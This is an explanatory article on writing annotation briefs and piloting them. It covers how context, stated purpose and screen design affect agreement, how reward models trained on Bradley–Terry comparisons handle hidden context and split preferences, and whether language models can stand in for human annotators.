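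Dsouza and Kovatchev did not test whether context helps. They deliberately kept the instructions vague, asking about "quality" without defining it and giving no extra information about the user. But their results suggest a risk in adding context only to disputed items to save money, because the items people dispute when they rate answers separately may not be the ones they dispute when they choose between answers.

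### Invented users and real ones

In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators judged whether a user's stated preference applied in 400 constructed situations, and they gave the same answer 99.25% of the time. They agreed less about which replies were acceptable. The high agreement shows that the situations were clear, but the users were fictional, so nobody could ask them whether the annotators were right.

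An invented user can also make the labels worse. Suppose 80% of people who ask about coffee are healthy and would be better served by the answer about its benefits. A model invents a user with hypertension, and 90% of annotators reasonably choose the warning. Two annotators then agree 82% of the time. If the project keeps the label but discards the invented details, its data will mark the warning as the better answer to the bare question, which is wrong for most people who ask it. Storing the context with each label avoids this mistake, and "What a reward model learns from labels made with context" covers its effects on training.

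The alternative is to ask the person who made the request. *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners* (Chouldechova and Mease, 2013) did this with web searches. Paid assessors contributed 23,530 queries from their own search histories. For samples of these queries, the person who made the search and up to five others compared two sets of results without being told whose query it was. In five experiments, the researchers had made one set worse, for example by moving lower-ranked results up the page.

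The owners chose the better set more often, although the difference was significant in only three of the five experiments. Here is how many assessors a researcher would need to show that one set was better:

| How the researchers made one set worse | Owners | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Used results from much further down the ranking | 19 | 24 |
| Swapped two high results with two lower ones | 191 | 322 |
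| Moved results 11 and 12 near the top | 60 | 60 |
| Moved one distant result up slightly | 1,381 | 1,545 |
| Dropped the third word of a long query | 24 | 43 |

Dropping a word from the query made the biggest difference. If someone searches for "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty", the results for "Chase Freedom double warranty" may look fine to a stranger, but the owner knows what she was trying to find. Owners may also have recognised results they had seen before, although the researchers designed the experiment in the first row to prevent this. "Better" meant closer to Google's own ranking, which was right on average but not for every query.

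This experiment measured accuracy rather than agreement, because each query had only one owner. A project that relies on real users can check whether they repeat their own choices, but it can't use inter-annotator agreement to check what an individual user wants.

Real users don't necessarily want an answer that uses everything known about them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. The same model wrote both answers, once with access to personal details from the user's profile and recent life and once without.

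| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer using personal details | Preferred the answer without them | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use details only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use details where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use details whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Automatic judges with access to the same personal details chose the personalised answer substantially more often than the users did. Even when the user strongly preferred one answer, a language-model judge predicted that preference only 59.6% of the time. The judge's input included many facts about the user, but not which of them the user wanted the chatbot to mention.

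This makes the checklist in the study by Malaviya and colleagues more worrying, because annotators who count how many details an answer takes into account may agree with each other while favouring an answer that the user would find intrusive or irrelevant. The problem may be smaller in that study, because the invented users' details were answers to questions about the request, whereas the memories came from other parts of people's lives.

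Users' own judgements can also change. When ten users repeated their comparisons three days later, they chose the same side 74% of the time if they had first called an answer much better, and 59% of the time if they had called it slightly better. A user's slight preference is therefore a poor standard for judging anyone else's label.

None of these experiments gave human outsiders a real user's context and tested whether it brought the outsiders' choices closer to the user's. That would be the most direct test of the advice for preference data, but it would require people to let strangers read about their lives. Participants in the memory study could edit their profiles, and the researchers avoided uploading participants' full chat histories.

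## What a reward model learns from labels made with context

Developers mainly use preference data to train a reward model, which scores any answer to any request. They then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. The reward model usually receives only the request and the answer, so it may lack information that annotators used to make their choices.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns comparisons into scores. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that someone prefers A depends only on the gap between them:

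P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If both answers have equal scores, the probability P that people choose A is 50%. The gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that people choose A, ln(P / (1 − P)). During training, the reward model adjusts its scores to match how often annotators chose each answer.

Suppose 70% of the people who send a request want answer A and 30% want answer B. Annotators who have a particular user in mind pick that user's preferred answer 90% of the time and make a mistake 10% of the time. If the task brief doesn't describe the user, each annotator silently imagines one. Suppose they imagine the two kinds of user in the right proportions. They then choose A 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), and two annotators agree 55% of the time (0.66² + 0.34²). The learned gap is ln(0.66 / 0.34), or about 0.66. (The match with 66% is a coincidence.)

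| What annotators know about the user | What the reward model receives | Annotators choosing A | Agreement between two annotators | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so each imagines a user | Request only | 66% | 55% | 0.66 |
| Always the first kind | Request only | 90% | 82% | 2.2 |
| First kind 70% of the time, second kind 30% | Request only | 66% | 82% when told the same thing | 0.66 |
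| First kind 70% of the time, second kind 30% | Request and kind of user | 90% or 10% | 82% when told the same thing | 2.2 or −2.2 |

Telling every annotator that the user is of the first kind raises agreement from 55% to 82%, and the best possible reward model predicts 90% of the labels instead of 66%. But the model's reward gap of 2.2 is wrong for the 30% of users who want B, for whom it should be −2.2, and neither agreement nor accuracy measures this error.

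The third row shows how a developer can waste good labels. Annotators given the same user description agree 82% of the time. But if the developer discards the descriptions before training, the labels look as noisy as if nobody had seen a description, and the reward model learns the same gap of 0.66. The reward model can serve both kinds of user only in the last row.

A small gap doesn't protect the minority either, because the next stage of training makes the chatbot more likely to give whichever answer scores higher. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, describes a penalty, set at 0.02, that discouraged the chatbot from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. With that penalty, a gap of 0.66 would in theory multiply the odds of giving A by e³³, or about 200 trillion. Training stops well short of this, but it still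 pushes the chatbot towards giving everyone A.

### Context the reward model never sees

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input. This includes the user an annotator imagines and the question she was asked. One of Anthropic's public datasets combines comparisons judged on helpfulness with others judged on harmlessness. When a request is dangerous, annotators judging helpfulness may prefer an answer that complies, while those judging harmlessness prefer a refusal. A reward model trained on both sets gets conflicting labels and no sign that the annotators were answering different questions.

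As *RewardUQ* (2026) explains, the Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has a fixed score and that all variation in the labels is random noise, so it can only treat such a conflict as noise.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained this way ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average chance of being preferred to the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which annotators compare every pair of answers equally often. With two answers, the rule is the same as a majority vote, but with three or more it can rank one answer above another that most annotators prefer.

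Suppose there are three answers about coffee: one covers only the benefits, one only the risks, and one both. Healthy users, who make up 60%, prefer the benefits answer, then the balanced one, then the risks. The other 40%, who have hypertension, prefer the balanced answer, then the risks, then the benefits. If annotators make no mistakes, the benefits answer beats each of the others 60% of the time. The balanced answer beats the benefits answer 40% of the time and the risks answer every time, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore gives the balanced answer the highest score, even though most users prefer the benefits answer.

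*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count tends to favour consensus candidates in this way, and lists its failures to follow the majority as a known defect. If the chatbot must give everyone the same answer about coffee, the compromise is probably the best choice. But if the comparisons had not included the risks answer, the benefits answer would have scored highest.

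The rule also doesn't account for how much each choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but poorer students may miss information that would help them afford college.

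Annotators who know how developers will use their labels may also have a reason to misreport their preferences. In the coffee example, if the healthy users pretended to like the balanced answer least, its average would fall to 40% and their favourite would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues raise this as a theoretical risk but did not test whether annotators do it.

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that real reward models are also bad at detecting split opinion. One model was trained on five-point helpfulness scores, averaged or otherwise combined across annotators. It scored the answers in a pair an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the better one, and still 1.34 points apart when some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

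Combining labels before training can contribute to this problem. In the example with answers A and B, if annotators imagine their own users and the project keeps only the majority choice from five labels per comparison, A wins about 78% of the time instead of 66%. This raises the learned gap from 0.66 to about 1.27, although nobody's preferences have changed. Training on every label avoids this exaggeration, but Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained this way still failed to separate divisive comparisons from ones annotators agreed on.

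Both groups of researchers propose reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. The range can show a developer that people disagree, which is useful for deciding whether a chatbot should ask a clarifying question. As Pitis and colleagues point out, it can't show which answer a particular user wants. To predict that, the reward model needs information about the user.

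### Giving the reward model the same context

Pitis and colleagues divide a reward model's possible error into the error it makes with the right context and the extra error from using the wrong one. In the example with A and B, a reward model that is perfectly accurate for both kinds of user but misclassifies the second kind as the first will be off by 4.4 (from −2.2 to 2.2). Better labels can't remove that error, so the developer has to supply the context or find a better way to infer it.

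Context helps a reward model only if the model can use it. Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned an existing reward model on about 34,000 comparisons, many of them from their dataset in which changing the context reverses the preferred answer.

| Context supplied | Accuracy before further training | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 51% |
| A criterion, such as "uses verified nutritional facts" | 87% | 98.5% |
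| A scenario describing the user | 75% | 96% |

The trained model had learned from the same kind of machine-written examples, which probably explains some of the very high accuracy. On a separate dataset with more varied instructions, accuracy rose from 68% to 79%. The extra training also made the model better at following an instruction to prefer bad answers, but the model still often failed to follow that instruction on real users' requests.

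The gain was much smaller when a model had to guess a real user's context. Pitis and colleagues took 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers to their own requests. Their reward model predicted 77% of the users' choices without context and 78% with a context that GPT-4 had guessed from the request and the two answers. When GPT-4 could also see which answer the user had chosen, accuracy rose to 91%. The 91% is partly circular, since the invented context could reveal the choice, but the small gain when GPT-4 couldn't see the choice suggests that plausible guesses about the user don't help much.

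A user's earlier choices may be a better guide. In another test, GPT-4 wrote a profile of an invented user from 32 of that user's choices. With this profile, the reward model predicted 76% of the user's other choices, compared with 53% without a profile and 80% with the true profile. GPT-4 Turbo had made the choices for the invented users. Real people are less consistent, so they would probably be harder to profile.

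### Whether a label reflects a preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators often don't know what they prefer even when they know who is asking, contrary to what the examples so far have assumed. They divide responses into four kinds and illustrate these with 44 cases from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. In each case, one person rated exactly the same exchange more than once, and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

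| Kind of response | What produces it | Example of one person's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but has to answer | An ordinary reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The person misreads the answer or the task | A reply that merely repeats the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 |
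| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, though it may not be settled | A reply agreeing that insurrection leaders can't be good people: 63 and 85 | 1 |

A better brief would probably help most with the middle two. An annotator who knows whether the chatbot should avoid judging public figures has a reason to rate the reply about Kanye West the same way each time. More context won't give her a strong view about the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?"

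The counts don't show how common each kind is, because Ghafouri and colleagues looked only at inconsistent ratings. They also classified the cases partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. Their finding that all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk were non-attitudes is therefore nearly true by definition.

They propose four tests for telling the kinds apart: repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the answers, and compare responses to different items that involve the same value. A genuine preference should produce consistent answers on all four tests, but so can an annotator's fixed assumption about who the user is.

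To study rewording, Ghafouri and colleagues used ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests from 0 to 100, using their own values and judgement. Across three pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to increase its power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The pairs aren't perfectly equivalent. For example, "ignoring alarms" sounds more reckless. For the third pair, two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of the ratings differed that much.

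Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own wording study, a pilot with 15 people and two pairs of requests. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points across the pairs, but the shift was statistically significant for only one pair. They report that about 13% of participants, or two people, changed a rating by at least 15 points. This is hard to reconcile with the average shifts, one of which must have been about 26 points. The pilot is too small to show how much wording matters, but it is a reason to run a larger study.

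Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, but the correct figure is probably 11.3%. They repeatedly drew groups of five annotators. The majority label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 prompts when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published figure is probably the sum of the two, since 28 of 150 is close to 18.6%. Some labels would also change if they kept a random half, particularly as Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen many borderline requests, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report that comparison.

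The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. Nobody in *PluriHarms* rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of requests. But Li and colleagues wrote the requests to range from harmless to clearly harmful. Someone who rates a question about avoiding self-harm at 10 and a request for self-harm methods at 90 may be paying close attention, yet this measure makes her look less consistent than someone who rates both at 90.

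Filtering out the "inconsistent" half of annotators would produce a stricter reward model, because they gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. It may also remove some of the people who were best at telling mild requests from serious ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves reward models.

### What developers have told annotators

Developers recognised early on that annotators needed more than a general question. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI's researchers gave annotators written instructions and about 100 example comparisons that the researchers had judged themselves. They reported that there was often no clear right answer and that low agreement made it hard to check annotators' work. Even the researchers found it difficult to label consistently, as they admitted in a passage that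 Pitis and colleagues quote.

According to the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI's annotators could not see the contexts in which people would read the answers. The researchers first asked them whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. They replaced it with more specific questions, such as whether the answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant or denigrated a protected group. For borderline cases, the instructions for the final evaluations suggested choosing the answer the annotator would rather receive from a customer assistant helping them with the task. That gave annotators a setting to imagine, although customers also used the model for many other things, including writing stories and classifying text.

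The researchers changed the instructions during the project. Annotators had to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases during the final evaluations. The long excerpt that OpenAI published comes from the evaluation instructions, so readers can't see the full wording used for the training labels. The reward model received only a request and an answer, with nothing to indicate which version of the instructions the annotator had followed.

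Annotators who worked on the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, even though all 19 who answered a voluntary survey said the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. A separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. Most comparisons in the training data had only one annotator, so the researchers could not tell whether a second person would have disagreed with those labels.

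Other developers replaced the general question with specific rules. Coyne describes a 2022 DeepMind project that asked annotators whether a chatbot had broken rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". Developers can also use a language model instead of annotators to compare answers against written principles, a method called constitutional AI. Neither method supplies missing facts about the user.

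OpenAI now publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Both are long documents about how the companies' models should behave, and both are far more specific than a request for helpful and harmless answers. But a company can write many different task briefs from the same document, and readers can't tell from it which parts annotators read, what they knew about the user, or how often they agreed.

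Coyne's 2026 survey of how developers use annotators still relies mainly on papers from 2019 to 2022, and finds that the reasons for design choices are often incomplete or missing. To judge whether context has improved a preference dataset, outsiders would need the exact brief annotators were given for each batch, the individual labels before any majority vote, and a record of which information the reward model also received.

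## Writing the task brief and testing it on a pilot

Each experiment described so far tested one part of a task brief, such as the question, the purpose or the thread. Together they suggest an order for writing a whole brief, but nobody appears to have tested the complete procedure.

The designer first writes one sentence stating the decision that the labels will inform, such as "The forum will hide a comment if at least three of five annotators say that it breaks rule 4." A sentence like "The labels will improve safety" is too vague because it doesn't specify what happens when annotators answer yes. If the labels will serve two purposes, such as hiding comments and training a chatbot, annotators probably need two questions.

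Annotators should answer the question that the decision depends on. If the forum wants to enforce a rule, annotators should decide whether a comment breaks it, since Balagopalan and colleagues found more violations when they counted features than when people applied a rule.

Annotators should get only the facts that a real decision-maker would have. A moderator can open the thread and knows which forum she is on, but she usually doesn't know the author's age or politics. For preference data, the decision-maker is the chatbot, so the brief should include only the user details that both the chatbot and the reward model will receive.

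The designer should also avoid revealing which answer she hopes for. "The forum will hide comments that break this rule" states a purpose, but "Help us clean up this forum" also suggests that most comments break the rule. Giving five examples of violations and none of acceptable comments suggests the same thing. A pair of similar comments, one that breaks the rule and one that doesn't, shows annotators where the line is.

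This doesn't justify hiding everything awkward. Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdWorkSheets*, a framework for documenting crowdsourced labels, point out that people need some information before they can decide whether to take a job, including the risk of distressing material and, if the project asks for personal details, what will happen to those details. By the same reasoning, annotators need to know the purpose if some of them would refuse to work for it.

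Finally, the designer keeps a copy of everything annotators saw. Díaz and colleagues ask dataset developers to document the exact instructions, how they chose the wording, how they checked that it was clear, and which risks they disclosed. If annotators saw different versions, the record should also link each label to the version its annotator saw.

Many researchers don't publish even the basic instructions. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025. Researchers had released their guidelines for 34.1% of the tasks and reported on annotator training for 18.7%. These figures are approximate, because a language model extracted them and even people found it hard to agree on whether guidelines were available. Reporting improved over the period, but more slowly after 2022, when the field's main conferences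 introduced a checklist for authors. Reporting was worst when annotators evaluated models, although these evaluations often support a paper's main claims.

### One brief before and after revision

Suppose the football forum begins with this brief, which uses a definition of toxicity that Díaz and colleagues take from earlier research:

> Help us clean up football forums! Read each comment and decide whether it is toxic. A toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or otherwise likely to make someone leave a discussion.
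>
> Toxic / Not toxic

A revised version might look like this:

> You will see comments from a football supporters' forum, each below the messages it replies to. Some contain slurs or threats. You can stop at any time, and we will pay you for the comments you have finished.
>
> The forum will hide a comment if at least three of five annotators say that it breaks this rule: "Do not wish death or injury on a real person." Other rules deal with insults.
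>
> A wish made as a joke still breaks the rule. Read each phrase in the context of its thread. "Someone should shoot him" breaks the rule if it is about the referee, but "He should shoot more" does not if it is about a striker.
>
> Does this comment break the rule? Yes / No / Can't tell from the messages shown
>
> Apply the rule even if you would have written a different one. We are not expecting any particular number of yes answers, and we will not reject your work because other people disagree with you.

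Under the first brief, annotators could reasonably disagree about "They should have put him down years ago" even after reading the thread. Under the second, they should answer yes if "him" is the striker and no if "him" is a dog, whatever they think of the joke. The forum can also use the "can't tell" answers to identify comments that need more context, which it would otherwise have to infer from disagreement.

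The promise about rejection removes one reason to guess what the majority will say. The forum can still include a few comments with obvious answers and reject careless work that gets them wrong.

This revision suits a forum that wants to apply one standard. A researcher who wanted members' own opinions could keep the thread and the warning but would have to remove the rule. In a hypothetical case study, Díaz and colleagues deliberately leave the definition of toxicity somewhat open, tell annotators to expect different interpretations, and ask for their personal judgement.

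### Designing the pilot

*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the traditional pilot, in which several annotators label the same documents and the team measures their agreement, then revises the guidelines to resolve ambiguities. This is a good way to find gaps in a brief, but higher agreement in the second round is weak evidence that the revision worked, because it may come from practice or from annotators discussing the difficult cases.

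In the case study by Díaz and colleagues, the team runs several small pilots with slightly different instructions and chooses the wording that annotators report as least confusing. These reports are worth collecting, but an annotator who has confidently misunderstood the task won't report any confusion.

A better test is a randomised comparison, in which a computer assigns each annotator to one of the two briefs and everyone labels the same items. Nobody should see both briefs, because Treiman and colleagues found that a purpose can keep influencing people who no longer see it.

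The two briefs should differ in only one element. The forum's revision changed the question, the rule, the purpose, the context and the answer options all at once, so a rise in agreement wouldn't show which change helped. To test the purpose alone, the forum could give everyone the revised brief but, for half of them, replace the clause about hiding comments with a neutral one of similar length. This would test the advice from Huang and colleagues. To test the thread as well, the forum could give four groups the purpose, the thread, both or neither, and see whether the purpose helps only people who know what the comment means.

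The pilot items should be a random sample of the ones that annotators will label in the real project. A pilot of only difficult comments will probably exaggerate both the disagreement and the benefit of a better brief. The share of a category in the sample can also affect how readily people apply it. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), in which annotators marked uses of a common phrase as annoying or legitimate, cites evidence of this effect. The researchers therefore kept some older papers in a batch of mostly recent ones. They also hid the source of each sentence, so that annotators who expected recent papers to be worse couldn't apply that expectation to individual items.

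Annotators should label some items again after a week or two, to measure whether they agree with themselves. If the repeats come too soon, annotators may remember their earlier answers. The forum's moderators should also label a few dozen of the comments, to catch mistakes that all the annotators share.

The pilot also has to check whether people took in the purpose. At the end, both groups can answer a multiple-choice question about what the forum will do with the labels. Suppose 25% of the people who never saw the purpose guess correctly, compared with 45% of those who did see it. Allowing for guessing, only about 27% of the second group took in the purpose (0.20 / 0.75). If the two groups' labels hardly differ, that would be weak evidence that the purpose doesn't matter.

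The main analysis should include everyone who started, even those who fail this question, because dropping them would undo the randomisation. People who remember a purpose are probably more careful than average, so comparing only them with everyone in the other group would make stating the purpose look more effective than it is. The designer should also count how many people in each group left after reading the brief.

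### Keeping the screens the same

A longer brief often brings new screens or questions, and these can affect the labels too. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five screen designs. Each annotator labelled up to 50 tweets from the same set of 3,000. Everyone read a tutorial that defined hate speech and offensive language and gave examples, and could look up the definitions at any time.

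| Screen design | Called offensive | Called hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

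The share of hate speech labels differed by up to 6.7 percentage points between versions of the task that used the same tweets and definitions. Balagopalan and colleagues found a gap of similar size in labels for clothing and comments when they changed the question itself. A designer who adds a purpose and also moves from one screen to two could easily mistake the effect of the screens for the effect of the purpose.

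Annotators used both labels least often when the labels appeared on one screen. They could tick either or both, so someone who had already ticked "offensive" may not have thought much about hate speech. Kern and colleagues suspect the one-screen design is also the most common, because it takes the fewest clicks.

The smaller differences are less certain than the reported tests suggest. The reported *t* value is 5.93 for the difference of 1.4 points in hate speech labels between the two designs with two screens per tweet. With about 9,000 labels per design, *t* would be only about 2 even if every label were independent. It should be lower still, because each annotator labelled about 50 tweets and some annotators are stricter than others, so the labels are not independent.

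A standard formula gives the size of this effect. If each person labels *m* items and a share *ρ* of the variation in labels comes from differences between people, the variance of the overall percentage is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 50 tweets per person and a *ρ* of 0.1, the variance is 5.9 times as large. The gap of 6.7 points would still be about four times its standard error, so it is probably real.

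Kern and colleagues also compared the majority labels from different designs. Alpha was between 0.48 and 0.60 for hate speech, and between 0.63 and 0.74 for offensive language. Some of this disagreement would have arisen even if they had used the same screens twice, because each majority came from only three people. When they trained models on each set of labels, the models trained on the single-screen labels were the worst at detecting offensive language, but only by two or three percentage points.

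Both groups in a pilot should see the same number of screens and questions, in the same layout, with the items in a new random order for each person, because labels can depend on when an item or question appears. In the two designs where annotators went through all the tweets twice, they used each label less often when it came second. Beck (2025) also reports in *Improving Annotation Quality* that annotators became slightly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they worked through a task.

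### A worked example

Suppose a pilot has 100 comments, and five annotators under each brief label every comment yes or no. Five annotators form ten pairs. If they split four to one on a comment, six pairs agree, all within the majority. If they split three to two, four pairs agree, three in the majority and one in the minority.

| Split | Matching pairs, out of 10 | Comments under the old brief | Comments under the new brief |
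|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 10 | 40 | 55 |
| 4–1 | 6 | 35 | 30 |
| 3–2 | 4 | 25 | 15 |

Mean pairwise agreement under the old brief is 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.71. Under the new brief it is 0.55 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.79, a gain of 0.08.

The gain could still be luck, because another 100 comments would give slightly different results. To estimate how different, the designer gives each comment a score of 1, 0.6 or 0.4 under each brief. The standard deviation of these scores is about 0.249 under the old brief and 0.241 under the new one. Comments that are clear under one brief tend to be clear under the other, so suppose the two scores correlate at 0.5. The standard error of the gain is then:

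√((0.249² + 0.241² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.249 × 0.241) / 100) ≈ 0.024

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 0.08, from about 0.03 to 0.13. The new brief probably helped, but the designer can't tell whether it helped a little or a lot. If the two groups had labelled different comments, the correlation would be zero and the interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.15. Using 400 comments instead of 100 would halve the width of either interval.

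This calculation treats the comments as independent, which is wrong if the same few people labelled all of them. Suppose five people work under each brief, and one of those with the old brief clicks at random. She matches each of the others half the time and belongs to four of the ten pairs on every comment. If the others agree at 0.79, she lowers the group's agreement to about 0.67 (0.6 × 0.79 + 0.4 × 0.5). That drop is larger than the gain in the example, but the brief didn't cause it. Adding more comments wouldn't help, because she would label those at random too.

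The true interval is therefore wider than 0.03 to 0.13, and the best remedy is to use more people. The designer could divide the comments into five batches of 20 and recruit ten people for each batch, with five randomly assigned to each brief. The number of labels would stay the same, but one careless person would affect only 20 comments and lower average agreement by about 0.02.

This design also allows a simple test that accounts for the shared annotators. A computer randomly reassigns the ten people in each batch to the two briefs, keeping each person's labels together, then recalculates the gain and repeats the process thousands of times. If reshuffling often produces a gain of at least 0.08, differences between the annotators could explain the result.

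### When the result is misleading

Even a gain that passes this test may not mean that the labels are better. The average can also hide what happened.

| What went wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|
| One label took over | Percentage agreement rises, but kappa or alpha doesn't, and annotators use the other label much less |
| Annotators gave the answer they thought the designer wanted | Labels shift in the direction of a hint, even on clear items, and match the moderators' labels less often |
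| Only one group of annotators converged | Agreement rises between members of that group but not between other pairs |
| Nobody read the new information | The labels hardly change, and both groups do equally well on the question about the purpose |

The gain of 0.08 in raw agreement in the worked example could come from annotators choosing one label more often, as in the kappa example in "The advice to explain the task, and how consistency is measured". If annotators answer yes 40% of the time under both briefs, Fleiss' kappa rises from 0.40 to 0.56. But if yes answers fall to 15% under the new brief, the same raw agreement gives a kappa of only 0.18. The designer has to check the mix of labels before interpreting the gain.

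It is harder to tell whether a hint in the brief has shifted the labels, because a clearer rule should also shift them. In their case study, Díaz and colleagues accept that some annotators will give the answers they think the team wants, and assume that these answers are randomly distributed. That assumption is risky if the brief contains a hint, because all the annotators read the same one and their guesses are likely to lean the same way. The moderators' own labels are the best check, provided the moderators label the comments without seeing the annotators' answers.

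Overall agreement can also rise when only one group of annotators agrees more. Suppose half the annotators are football fans, and the new brief raises agreement among them from 0.71 to 0.95 because they recognise its examples. Agreement among the other annotators, and between the two groups, stays at 0.71. Overall agreement still rises to about 0.77. The designer can detect this only by calculating agreement separately for pairs of fans, pairs of non-fans and mixed pairs, which requires asking everyone a few background questions before they read the brief.

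### Whether a language model can replace the human pilot

A model can label thousands of comments under ten different briefs in an afternoon. This would be a quick way to choose a brief if changes in the instructions affected models' labels and people's labels similarly.

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, tested this by making the same changes to the instructions they gave people and five models. The tasks were rating how offensive a text was and identifying an emotion. For each task, they compared a basic instruction with nine variations, such as adding definitions, reversing the order of the labels, introducing typing errors or asking for a confidence score. Ten people labelled each text under each variation, and nobody saw more than one variation of the same task.

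People's labels changed significantly in 8 of the 18 comparisons. Different label sets had the largest effects, as expected, because people were choosing from different answers. For offensiveness, people's labels were also affected by definitions of the task and labels, a reversed label order and a request for a confidence score. Most of the same changes had large effects on the models' labels. But when Li and colleagues added a request to be careful, people's emotion labels changed significantly while the models' labels hardly changed.

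Their tests treat the texts as independent even though each person labelled 20 of them, so some of the weaker results, including the one about being careful, may be due to chance. The five models are also small or old by current standards. More importantly for a designer, none of the variations stated what the labels were for, so the experiment can't show whether models react to a purpose as people do.

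A newer study, *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026), found that context can lead a model to label more replies toxic and people to label fewer. Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from Anthropic, labelled about 980,000 replies to news comments. It called 22.4% of them toxic when it saw only the reply, and 30.9% when it also saw the parent comment. For people, the study used the 9,903 replies that Xenos and colleagues had relabelled. The original annotators, who didn't see the parent comment, called 7.2% of these toxic, while new annotators who saw it called 1.2% toxic.

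Part of the fall in toxic labels among people may have come from using different annotators, and a different number of them per reply. But a forum that relied on Haiku to predict the effect of showing the thread would have expected more toxic labels, whereas people gave fewer.

Yue and Vance traced many of Haiku's mistakes to the word "you". Among comments that most people considered acceptable, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human annotator flagged 6% and 10%. People address each other more often in deeper replies, so Haiku's labels wrongly showed toxicity increasing as a thread went on. A clarification that would help a person can have an unexpected effect on a model. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself slightly reduced the share of comments it flagged, but made the false trend stronger.

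A model's consistency is also a poor guide to people's. When Yue and Vance had Haiku label about 60,000 comments again, it changed only 2.4% of its decisions about what to flag. People changed about a quarter of their labels in the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, which used deliberately difficult items. Five runs of one model will agree with each other under almost any brief.

The case for asking a model to predict people's answers is stronger. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of a group, such as women, would find a comment toxic, then compared the estimates with the judgements of at least 50 group members per comment. One estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five group members' answers. Turning on reasoning could make the estimates worse, because the model began to apply its own standard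 instead of predicting what people would say.

A designer could use such estimates to predict how often annotators will agree. But Amin and colleagues only tested predictions of what people think. They did not test whether models can predict how people's answers change under a new brief, and the results from Yue and Vance are a reason to doubt that they can. Amin and colleagues also consider people indispensable for small or very specific groups, and when the aim is to let the people affected take part.

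Models may be more useful for preparing a human pilot. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, most models changed their labels between prompts more often on texts that people had disagreed about. A designer could have a model label comments under several versions of a draft brief, look at the comments whose labels keep changing, and fix any obvious gaps in the rule before paying annotators.

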